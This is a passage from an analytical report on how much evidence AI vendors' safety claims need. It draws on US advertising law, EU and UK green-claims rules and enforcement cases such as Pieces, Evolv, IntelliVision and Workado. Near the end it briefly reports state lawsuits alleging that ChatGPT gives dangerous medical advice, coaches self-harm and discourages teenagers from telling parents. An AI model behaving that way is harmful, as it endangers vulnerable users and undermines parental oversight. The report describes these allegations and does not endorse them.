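To mark a claim unsupported, an analyst needs some idea of how much support is enough. There is no settled standard for AI, but advertising regulators resolved much of this question decades ago in disputes over tyres and sunburn lotion, and most of their reasoning applies to AI claims.

### Express claims, implied claims and the overall impression

In the United States, a seller needs proof for any objective claim it makes about its product, whether express or implied. An objective claim is one that could be true or false. In its policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) says it identifies implied claims by reading the whole document, looking at which phrases stand next to each other, and asking what a reasonable member of the intended audience would conclude. If reasonable readers could take two meanings from an advertisement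 and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

The claim "blocks 99% of attacks" expressly states a rate. Many readers would also take it to mean that the rate holds for the attacks their own company will face, so the vendor needs proof of that too.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text lower down may not correct a false headline, because some readers will see only the headline. An analyst who splits a passage into single claims can miss what they imply together. The fictional vendor does not state in any of its five claims that an outsider tested the assistant, but a reader who finds a certificate beside two precise figures could easily believe that one did. After splitting a passage, the analyst should reread it as a whole and record any implied claim as a separate entry.

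The audience also matters. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and an AI vendor could argue that a bank's buyers should know enough not to read much into a slogan.

### Puffery

Puffery is praise too general for the law to treat as a statement of fact, so the seller does not have to prove it. US courts usually ask whether a claim is specific and measurable. The Ninth Circuit's *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024) cites an older case about lamps for home movies. The claim that a lamp was far brighter than any earlier lamp was puffery, but "35,000 candle power and 10-hour life" was a factual claim.

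The Oracle case is close to enterprise AI. Rimini Street sells support for Oracle's software, and Oracle sued it for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The appeals court held that eight statements comparing the two companies' security, such as the claim that Rimini's customers were more secure, were puffery. Oracle had offered no objective measure of security, and the judges reasoned that no product can offer complete security. But the court held that Rimini's claim to provide "holistic security" was a statement of fact. The trial court had found that, in the industry, the phrase means protection at every layer of a system, including the source code, which Rimini did not protect.

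The judges disagreed about three further statements, which said in effect that customers hardly needed Oracle's security patches. The majority considered these a closer case but still called them puffery, partly because Oracle's customers were sophisticated companies. Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing* notes that Judge Jay Bybee dissented on this point.

Judges can also disagree about nearly identical words. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2015) reported that a California court dismissed "background checks you can trust" as puffery but treated "strictest safety standards possible" as a factual claim, even though Uber added that it was "committed to" safety. A year later, a New York court read much the same wording and found all of it too boastful and vague to be factual. Its judge pointed out that a company with the strictest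 possible standards could not "improve them every day" (Tushnet, 2016, *XYZ Two Way Radio Service v. Uber Technologies, Inc*). Courts are still divided, and one that heard a case about child car seats noted the disagreement over Uber and decided that "highest standards of safety" was too general to enforce (Tushnet, 2026).

Technical vocabulary may make a claim harder to dismiss as puffery. Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) describes an investors' lawsuit in which statements using AI terminology survived an early challenge but plain-English versions did not. The law firm attributes the difference to judges' reluctance to rule on specialised terms before hearing from experts.

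### "Safe by design"

The case for treating "safe by design" as puffery is fairly strong because the phrase includes no number or specific harm. Oracle's expert conceded that specialists can reasonably disagree about what counts as adequate security, and AI safety is less settled than software security.

The best precedent on the other side is *Firestone Tire Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), in which the Sixth Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that Firestone's 1967 and 1968 advertising campaign for "The Safe Tire" was deceptive. Both sides agreed that Firestone had used the best quality control known to the industry, and that no known method could guarantee that every tyre was free of defects. In Firestone's own survey, 15.3% of tyre buyers thought the advertisement meant that every tyre was free of defects or was absolutely safe however they used it. The judges were reluctant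 to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled even 10% of buyers. The FTC's order required any future safety claim to come with a statement that conditions such as tyre pressure and vehicle weight affect safety.

The two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions from almost the same fact, that a tyre maker cannot rule out every defect and a software company cannot rule out every breach. The Sixth Circuit decided that this made an unqualified promise of safety deceptive, while the Ninth Circuit decided that it made comparisons of security a matter of opinion. Part of the reason is that Firestone was advertising to ordinary motorists, and the Sixth Circuit had to give the FTC's findings great weight. Rimini was advertising to large companies, its case was a dispute between competitors, and the Ninth Circuit rules against liability when truth or falsity is a close question.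 A vendor selling AI to banks has an audience like Rimini's, but it claims, as Firestone did, that its product is safe, not just safer than another.

"By design" could also acquire a trade meaning, as "holistic security" did. To engineers, making something safe by design generally means removing a hazard instead of adding a guard against it. An assistant with no access to the payments system is safe by design against unauthorised transfers, but one that has access and a filter to catch bad requests is not. If a court accepted that meaning, an engineer could check whether the vendor's slogan was true.

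In marketing to businesses, "safe by design" on its own would probably count as puffery in a US lawsuit between competitors. When it is followed by a 99% success rate and an error rate, it reads more like a summary of test results. The FTC once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery because the advertisement's other exaggerations made the words more credible, and it could make a similar argument here. Whatever the legal answer, a buyer should not rely on the phrase if the vendor's lawyers would defend it by saying that no reasonable buyer would.

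### A reasonable basis before speaking

For claims that do need proof, the FTC (1984) requires the seller to have a "reasonable basis" before publishing them. An objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, and buyers would trust the claim less if they knew there were none. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article on the 1972 decision that established the doctrine, emphasises that a seller without such grounds therefore breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

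The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how strict an order should be, but that evidence does not replace the missing earlier proof. An analyst should therefore compare the date of a test with the date the claim first appeared. If the fictional vendor published its 99% figure online in September and ran its first test in November, it would have had no basis for the figure in September, even if the November results showed that the figure was right.

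A second Firestone advertisement shows what kind of evidence falls short of a reasonable basis. Firestone advertised that its Wide Oval tyre would "stop 25% quicker". Its evidence was ten runs on a single day, on one wet, smooth concrete surface, at 15 miles an hour. The Wide Oval stopped in an average of 53.2 feet and a narrower Firestone tyre in 75.8, a 29.8% difference that exceeded the advertised figure. Nobody disputed the test's accuracy, but the FTC objected that results from one surface could not support a claim about driving in general. Its expert witness described testing about 65 sets of tyres on five surfaces. The judges upheld the FTC but said they were "by no means sure" that the claim was untrue. In the terms used for AI claims, it was overextended but had not been shown to be false.

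### The Pfizer factors

The FTC weighs six factors, named after the Pfizer decision, to decide how much evidence a reasonable basis requires. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) describes this as essentially a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the fictional assistant explains loan terms to a bank's customers, and the claim is "fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers".

The first factor in the FTC's list is the type of claim. This one concerns safety, and safety claims generally need stronger evidence than others, according to Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*. The next factor is the product. The FTC is less worried about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because disappointed customers stop buying them. An AI assistant on an annual contract is expensive, and a buyer could use it for months without noticing a rare error.

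A false claim could do serious harm here, because a customer might take out a loan based on a wrong answer. The same error rate would matter much less in an assistant that suggests slide titles. The FTC weighs such harm against the benefits of a truthful claim. If the figure is right, the bank could reasonably reduce its human checking and answer customers faster, and a standard of proof that no vendor could meet would keep that information from buyers.

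The amount of proof to require also depends on what it costs to produce. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a product makes fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers, the vendor would need about 300,000 answers with no severe errors. If a reviewer earning $50 an hour spent two minutes on each answer, the work would take 10,000 hours and cost $500,000. A claim of fewer than 1 severe error per 1,000 answers would need only about 3,000 clean answers, which would cost $5,000 to review. High cost is a reason to accept less evidence if buyers would otherwise learn nothing, but it is a weak reason if the vendor could have supported a more modest claim for a hundredth of the price.

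The last factor is how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. Kelley Drye calls this the most important consideration, but it is hard to apply to AI because the experts have not agreed.

### "Tests show" and scientific evidence

A seller that cites proof for a claim must have at least the proof it cites. It needs tests to say "tests prove" and an independent tester to say "independently tested", and the same rule applies to "proven". Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* describes a 2026 case in which the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, examined an AI fall detector for care homes whose maker advertised it as "proven to reduce falls" and more than 99% accurate.

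A claim can imply testing without using the word "tests." The Sixth Circuit thought it entirely reasonable to infer scientific testing from Firestone's use of a comparison and a percentage. By that reasoning, the fictional vendor's claims of 99% and 1 in 100,000 imply that somebody ran tests, so a forecast by the engineering team would not be enough proof.

For health, safety and environmental claims, the FTC often demands "competent and reliable scientific evidence". It usually defines this as work that qualified people conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. A careful AI vendor can meet the requirements for qualified people and objectivity, but general acceptance is harder to show when methods change every few months.

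In a 2025 settlement over an AI text detector, the FTC asked for "competent and reliable evidence" that is sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness (*Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI*, 2025). The timeliness requirement suits products whose makers keep replacing the underlying model. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell says the standard for AI performance claims is still developing, but expects it to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

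### What environmental rules add

Environmental marketing rules cover terms like "eco-friendly" and "green", which are as vague as "safe", though the rules don't govern claims about AI safety.

In its 2012 Green Guides, the FTC advises companies not to make unqualified general claims of environmental benefit, because a word like "eco-friendly" suggests many benefits and a seller is highly unlikely to be able to prove them all. The seller can instead name a specific benefit, as in "eco-friendly: made with recycled materials", if it can prove that benefit and the rest of the advertisement doesn't imply others. Vague wording therefore increases what the seller must prove, whereas courts can treat a vague boast about security as puffery that needs no proof. Applied to AI, the FTC's approach would require a vendor that writes "safe by design" to prove every kind of safety a reasonable buyer might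 understand by it, or to say which kind it means. However, the Green Guides are advice, and the FTC would still have to show deception under the general law.

The 2016 edition of ISO 14021, the international standard for environmental claims that companies make without outside certification, prohibits phrases such as "environmentally safe" and "environmentally friendly". It also prohibits claims that nobody could verify without seeing confidential business information, and requires companies to reassess their claims when technology or competing products change. AI vendors that keep their test reports confidential would struggle to meet the verification rule.

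The UK Competition and Markets Authority's 2021 Green Claims Code sets out six principles. Claims must be truthful, clear and substantiated. They must also make fair comparisons, take account of a product's whole life cycle and not hide important information. An AI vendor that published only its favourable test results would not meet the last principle.

The European Union has the strictest rules. Since 27 September 2026, Directive 2024/825 has barred companies from making generic environmental claims to consumers unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Companies also may not display a sustainability label unless it comes from a public authority or is based on a certification scheme with independent checks. CMS's *The EU Green Claims Directive* summarises these bans. The directive also forbids companies to present a legal requirement for all products of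 the same kind as a special feature of their own, a practice similar to the "CFC-free" claim.

In March 2023 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the Green Claims Directive, that would have specified how to prove the claims that remain. It covered claims to consumers and required outside verification, according to *Green Claims Directive withdrawn* by DNV, which sells certification. On 20 June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and negotiators cancelled their next meeting, but the Commission's 2026 programme still listed the proposal as pending (dates from the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*). The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, proposed withdrawing initiatives that lacked enough support. The same day, the Austrian chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026),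 welcomed the "definitive" withdrawal of the Green Claims proposal. WKÖ is not neutral, since it had lobbied against the burden on companies, but there is little reason to expect a revival.

Europe has a ban on vague environmental claims but lacks the detailed method of proof that was meant to accompany it. Gros (2026) reported in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies would have no clear way to prove their claims.

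### Which rules protect business buyers

Many of these rules protect only consumers, and some that cover sales to businesses give a misled buyer no right to sue.

| Rule | Covers claims made to businesses? | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| US FTC Act | Yes | The FTC, but not the buyer |
| US Lanham Act | Yes | Companies whose sales or reputation suffer, usually competitors |
| FTC Green Guides | Yes, for environmental claims | The FTC, through the FTC Act |
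| ISO 14021 | Yes, if the seller adopts it | The buyer, if the contract requires it |
| UK Green Claims Code | Mainly a guide to consumer law; separate regulations from 2008 ban misleading advertising to businesses | Public authorities |
| EU Directive 2024/825 | No | National authorities and others with standing under consumer law |
| EU Directive 2006/114 on misleading advertising | Yes | National courts or authorities, which can require the advertiser to produce evidence |

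The US Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that even a business misled by a supplier into buying an inferior product cannot sue under the Lanham Act. Some state laws help smaller companies. Texas, for example, lets businesses sue over deceptive trade practices but excludes those with assets of $25 million or more. A large bank that believed the fictional vendor's web page would have to rely mostly on its contract and the general law of misrepresentation. If the bank repeated the vendor's assurance to its own customers, consumer law would apply to the bank.

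### Minimum proof for AI claims

The following table adapts these rules to AI. It is a proposed minimum for buyers and analysts and has no legal force. The Pfizer factors are a reason to ask for more proof when errors could do serious harm. "On sale" refers to the complete product a customer receives, including its filters and settings, not just the underlying model.

| Type of claim | Who tested | Which version | Which conditions | How many trials | What the seller should admit it left out |
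|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | Engineers who can explain the design | The one on sale | A list of harms, with the feature that prevents each | Repeated attempts to cause each harm | Harms the design does not prevent |
| Resistance to attack | People who did not build the defences | The one on sale | Attackers who adapt to the defences, in the languages customers use | Several hundred distinct attacks, for a figure such as 99% | Kinds of attack nobody tried |
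| Error rate | Reviewers who know the subject | The one on sale | Questions like those of real customers, with "severe" defined in advance | About 300,000 answers with no severe error, for 1 in 100,000 | Topics, languages and answers the reviewers could not judge |
| Better than a rival | Someone who gave both products the same test | Current versions of both | The same questions and comparable settings | Enough to rule out luck | Tests on which the rival did better |
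| Certification | An accredited certification body | The current certificate | The scope printed on the certificate | Not applicable | Products and offices outside the scope |
| Legal compliance | Someone who can name each duty and explain how the product meets it | The one on sale | The customer's country and intended use | Depends on the duty | Duties that fall on the customer |

A vendor's own tests can be a reasonable basis for a claim if the vendor ran them properly and discloses enough for a buyer to judge them, so the table does not always require an outside tester. Outside testing is essential when the claim says it took place, and desirable when the buyer has no way to check the claim.

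The table shows what the buyer can request for each claim in the fictional sentence. It also gives the vendor an honest alternative if its evidence is weaker than its wording implies. The results in the last column are invented.

| Claim | What the buyer should request | What the vendor could write with less evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe by design | The harms the design prevents, and how | "The assistant cannot change customer records" |
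| Blocks 99% of attacks | A dated report on several hundred distinct attacks, with every success listed | "Our staff tried 800 published attacks in English on version 4.2, and 8 succeeded" |
| Fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers | The definition of "severe", and the reviewers' results for about 300,000 answers | "Reviewers found no severe errors in 3,000 answers about loans" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certified | The certificate, with its holder, scope and expiry date | "Our company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the assistant's development" |
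| Complies with the EU AI Act | A list of the duties that apply, with evidence for each | "In October 2026 we checked the assistant against the Act's transparency duties" |

The rewritten claim about attacks still describes a 99% success rate, since 8 failures in 800 is 1%. But a reader can now see that the attacks were public, all in English, and chosen by the vendor's own employees. A bank with Spanish-speaking customers would know to ask for results on attacks in Spanish.

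### Whether AI testing is too immature for a standard

A vendor could object that any fixed standard of proof is premature because experts haven't agreed on how to test AI systems, attackers keep inventing new methods, and a test that is hard now may be easy within months. A fixed minimum could also make safety-washing worse. If the standard required several hundred attacks, a careless vendor could run several hundred easy ones and advertise that it had met the standard, while a small vendor with a good product might be unable to afford the testing.

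These are good reasons not to set a universal pass mark, and the table doesn't contain one. They are weaker reasons to excuse a vendor from saying what it tested. Firestone lost because it had tested its tyres on one surface and advertised as if it had tested them on all surfaces, not because the science of tyres was immature. Anyone could see the mismatch by comparing the advertisement with the test. The fictional vendor also chose to publish a percentage, and a company confident enough to write "99%" cannot also argue that what it claims is impossible to measure.

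Rimini escaped liability for its comparisons partly because the court had no objective measure of security before it. If the objection were accepted in full, immature testing would excuse AI vendors in the same way. They would have the most freedom to boast about the properties that buyers are least able to check, and little reason to help develop better tests.

Reviewers already assess AI claims, even though the science is unsettled. In *NAD Decision Provides Guidance on Substantiating AI Claims*, Mon (2026) found a useful framework for these claims in a National Advertising Division decision about a baby monitor. Part of the table will still go out of date. The number of answers needed to support an error rate is arithmetic and won't change, but what counts as a realistic attack will, so an analyst should date that column and revise it at least as often as vendors replace their models.

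## Safety claims that regulators have challenged

In 2024 and 2025, four American AI companies settled with Texas or the FTC over what they had told customers about accuracy, bias or safety. Texas brought the case against Pieces Technologies, which had advertised almost the same error rate as the fictional vendor. The FTC brought the cases against Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado.

The cases are a good test of the nine claim codes because there is a public account of what each company said and why an authority objected. But none went to trial, so the product faults described below are allegations unless the company or an outside body confirmed them. Each code is the one that would fit if the authority was right.

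### Pieces Technologies

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts notes and summaries of hospital patients' care. According to Healthcare Dive, the company claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. The two figures are equal, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000. Without definitions, a hospital could not tell whether Pieces had measured two kinds of error or reported one result under two names.

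At least four major Texas hospitals used Pieces' products. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the company's advertising claim that its software drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". The error rate matters because staff who don't write a note may not read it closely either. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. If the advertised rate applied to each summary, at most about 54 would contain a severe error, and at ten times that rate, about 540 would.

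The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals (Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* has both sides' statements). The state alleged only that the claims "may have violated" its consumer law. In the settlement, it released any legal claims based on the figures, as Holland & Knight (2024) explain, so this case will not produce a ruling on whether the figures were accurate.

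Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which Pieces said did not mention the safety of its products. The company pointed out that the industry has no standard way to classify the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries.

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picks summaries at random for checking. A second AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviews and corrects the flagged summaries. This process can undercount errors because the physician sees only what the second AI flags. If that AI catches half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the measured one. A hospital would need to know how many errors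 the second AI misses, and whether Pieces calculated the rate before or after the physicians' corrections.

Pieces paid no penalty under the agreement. If it advertises such figures, it must disclose what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask to end it after one.

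If Texas was right, Pieces' claim was false, but the remedy mostly addresses a different problem: readers could not tell what "severe" meant. Coding the claim as "unsupported" would be wrong, because Pieces had a method and gave Texas its calculations.

### Evolv

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that it advertised as finding weapons without making people empty their pockets. When the FTC sued the company in November 2024, schools made up half of its business, generally on multiyear contracts. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled the schools by claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and outperform metal detectors.

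In October 2022 someone stabbed a student with a seven-inch knife that a school's scanner had reportedly missed. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of unarmed people trigger an alarm, a school of 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 of them every morning.

A more sensitive scanner detects more knives but also flags more laptops. Each of Evolv's main claims might therefore be roughly true at some setting, while no setting makes both true at once. An analyst who tested the claims separately could pass them both. The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) avoids this problem by listing the two abilities separately and then adding "the ability to detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items" as a third subject. An analyst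 should likewise add a joint claim whenever a buyer needs two things at the same time.

The FTC's second charge concerned a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had promoted as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences. This is close to borrowed authority, though the endorsement existed and only its independence was in doubt. A plainer example is Evolv's claims of testing and approval by the UK government, which the BBC had reported earlier in 2024 were false.

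Evolv disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), its interim chief executive said the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". This understates the complaint, which alleged that Evolv's Express scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity.

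The order, which a judge signed on 5 December 2024, forbids Evolv from making performance claims without competent and reliable evidence. It also gave schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 a 60-day window to cancel them. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after more than 45 days of use. Presumably the excluded schools had relied more on their own experience than on the advertising. Evolv estimated that the right to cancel affected about 237 of its 5,323 scanners and $3.9 million of annual revenue. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* suggests that few schools used it.

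All five commissioners voted for the settlement, but Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected to giving schools the right to cancel their contracts. The FTC had sued under a section of its statute that allows injunctions. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC could not use that section to recover money for victims. Evolv's contracts had no cancellation clause, so Holyoak thought the FTC was rewriting them and effectively giving schools a refund. She compared the schools to a customer whom a car dealer deceives into buying an extended warranty. The FTC could order the dealer to stop lying, but she doubted that the Supreme Court would let it undo the sale.

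Ferguson thought Holyoak's view sensible but disagreed. He argued that a contract obtained by misrepresentation is voidable anyway, and that the order only stopped Evolv from collecting future fees and didn't make it return past ones. He still put the remedy "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. Both commissioners accepted that this kind of case could not recover what the schools had already paid, so buyers have good reason not to count on a regulator for compensation.

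### IntelliVision

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers, system integrators and other large customers. Its parent company also sold consumers home security products that contained some of this software. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, quotes claims from IntelliVision's website between 2018 and 2024, including that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on "millions of faces".

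The FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and made variants of those images. The website also mentioned training on "millions of images", which could be true if there were enough variants, but the FTC's charge was only about "millions of faces". These are different claims, though a hurried analyst might confuse them, because variants of one person's photograph do little to train the software on other people's faces.

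IntelliVision had also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. NIST, the US standards agency, had tested its algorithms and published the results. By one measure of error, the algorithms were not among the best 100 in December 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

The FTC worded its charges against IntelliVision according to its evidence. It called the company's claims about accuracy and training data "false or misleading". For the claims about bias, it also alleged in the alternative that they "were not substantiated", so it could have won on those by showing only that IntelliVision lacked proof. Lawyers have good reason to plead both, but analysts reading such a complaint should record falsehood and missing proof separately.

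"Bias" raised a further problem because people disagree about what it means. Ferguson addressed this in another *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), issued a week after the one on Evolv. He refused to endorse the view that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group. Bias might instead depend, for example, on the developers' intentions or how carefully they trained the system. But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so he thought it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

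This is stricter than coding an undefined word as vague and waiting for the seller to define it. By Ferguson's reasoning, "zero gender or racial bias" is best coded primarily as unsupported, with vague as a second code.

IntelliVision also claimed that its "anti-spoofing" technology prevented anyone from tricking the system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company's testing had not compared demographic groups and was insufficient for such an unqualified claim, which makes the claim overextended. IntelliVision settled, and the FTC voted 5–0 to approve a final order that bars the company from making claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing without competent and reliable testing. The FTC noted that each violation of a final order could cost up to $51,744.

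### Workado

Workado sells a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and it claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing and was right about 53% of the time on other AI-generated text. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* reports, citing the complaint, that Workado had not built or trained the model and had not tested whether the accuracy held for the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. Any application vendor that repeats a model developer's results is in the same position.

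Truth in Advertising described the result as barely better than a coin toss, which may be unfair. If the 53% refers only to AI-written text, as the FTC's wording suggests, the detector missed 47 of every 100 such texts. Its usefulness would also depend on how often it labeled human writing as AI-written, which the 53% doesn't measure. Either way, the figure is far below 98%.

Workado overextended the 98% claim by applying the figure to text on which nobody had tested it. The claim was also false if the 53% result is right. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's decision in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

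The proposed order would help any buyer by requiring Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim about how well a detector worked. When the FTC announced the final order, it listed duties to have evidence for every claim and to retain it, but did not mention the posting requirement. A buyer would need to check the text of the final order before citing that requirement as a precedent.

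### How well the codes fit

The next table applies the rule that a claim contradicted by reliable evidence is false, whatever else is wrong with it.

| Company | Claim | Main code, if the authority was right | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | False | Vague |
| Evolv | Detects all weapons | False | None |
| Evolv | Detects weapons while ignoring harmless items | False | Overextended |
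| Evolv | "Fully independent" testing | False | Borrowed authority |
| IntelliVision | Among the most accurate on the market | False | Poor comparison |
| IntelliVision | Trained on millions of faces | False | None |
| IntelliVision | "Zero gender or racial bias" | Unsupported | Vague |
| IntelliVision | Photos and videos cannot fool it | Overextended | None |
| Workado | 98% accurate on all types of AI text | False | Overextended |
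| Workado | Trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays | False | None |

Eight of the ten claims have the same main code, so that column barely distinguishes the cases. The second column shows more about how each company went wrong and what would have prevented it. For example, Workado needed to test marketing copy, and Evolv needed a tester that worked without its help. Anyone who applies the codes to enforcement cases should publish both columns.

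The codes "irrelevant", "substituted meaning" and "outdated" do not appear. Each can apply to an accurate claim, and accurate claims are harder to challenge as deceptive.

### AI washing at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) AI cases have mostly been about whether a company used AI as it said. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed that its AI used client data to help choose investments, but the SEC found that Delphia did not have that capability. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

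Presto Automation is a closer comparison because its customers were businesses. It sold an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had told investors the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no penalty.

A company like Presto, which uses people to correct its AI, has a reason to hide them if it wants the AI to look capable (AI washing), and a reason to exaggerate how much they check if it wants the AI to look safe (safety-washing). In both cases, a buyer should ask what share of the output a person sees before it is used.

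The SEC was also investigating Evolv when the FTC settled with the company, according to StateScoop. Both agencies can act against a company over the same sales pitch on behalf of different victims, but an SEC case about misled investors does not by itself release a customer from a contract.

### Why case counts do not measure safety-washing

The FTC can bring a complaint with only "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and a settlement ends the dispute before a court hears the evidence. A company might settle because the allegations are right, or because a trial would cost more than the remedy. The mild terms that Pieces and Evolv accepted fit either explanation.

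Agencies also choose cases they expect to win. NIST had already published test results that contradicted IntelliVision's claims. Evolv had faced years of critical press coverage and a stabbing, and the Utica schools superintendent, a former customer, had told the BBC that the system "truly, truly does not find knives". Workado had published a precise figure that a tester could check. A company that wrote only "trustworthy AI" would have given investigators much less to test.

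Suppose vendors make 1,000 misleading safety claims in a year, of which 800 are vague and 200 contain a number. If regulators challenge 2% of the numerical claims and none of the vague ones, they will bring four cases, all about numerical claims. Someone who counted the cases would wrongly conclude that misleading claims are rare and almost always numerical. Companies might also learn to remove numbers from their advertising, which would lead to fewer cases and leave buyers with less information.

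A rise in cases can also reflect an agency's timetable. In autumn 2024 the FTC announced five AI actions at once under the name Operation AI Comply. This grouping is weak evidence that vendors had become less honest. The cases are more useful as examples of wording that an authority was willing to challenge and of evidence that it thought inadequate.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The best-known actions of 2026 are about consumers. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, in an inquiry it had opened that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC was also investigating METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

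On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC demanded marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. With both sets of documents, the FTC could compare what each company advertised with what its staff knew at the time, which no outside analyst can do.

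The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned those investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them. An investigation is a weaker sign of wrongdoing than a complaint, and these reports describe no charge against Anthropic or OpenAI. A rival's salesperson who tells a bank that either company is "under investigation for unsafe AI" is exaggerating what the FTC has established.

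Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, each in its own courts under consumer protection laws. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

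OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said its safeguards for teenagers are "designed to reduce exposure" to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and that outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour. It also called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". "Designed to reduce exposure" is a more modest claim than "safe", but it still needs evidence of how much the safeguards reduce exposure.

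A business buyer should be careful about applying these cases to its own purchase, because the suits concern a consumer chatbot and some of the harms they describe are to children. A bank that builds a loan assistant on an OpenAI model may use different settings, filters and instructions, and its customers will ask different questions. The Pieces and Evolv cases are better guides for the bank, even though those companies are much smaller, because the disputed claims were about how well a product did the job an organisation bought it for.

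### The FTC's proposal on altered outputs

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that could affect how vendors describe their safeguards. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) summarises the theory behind it: AI companies market their products as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible, and a developer that steers answers towards another goal without saying so is probably deceiving them. *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* (Law360) reports that the FTC aimed the proposal at companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with state AI laws. The FTC singled out a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination, which *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes the state had already repealed.

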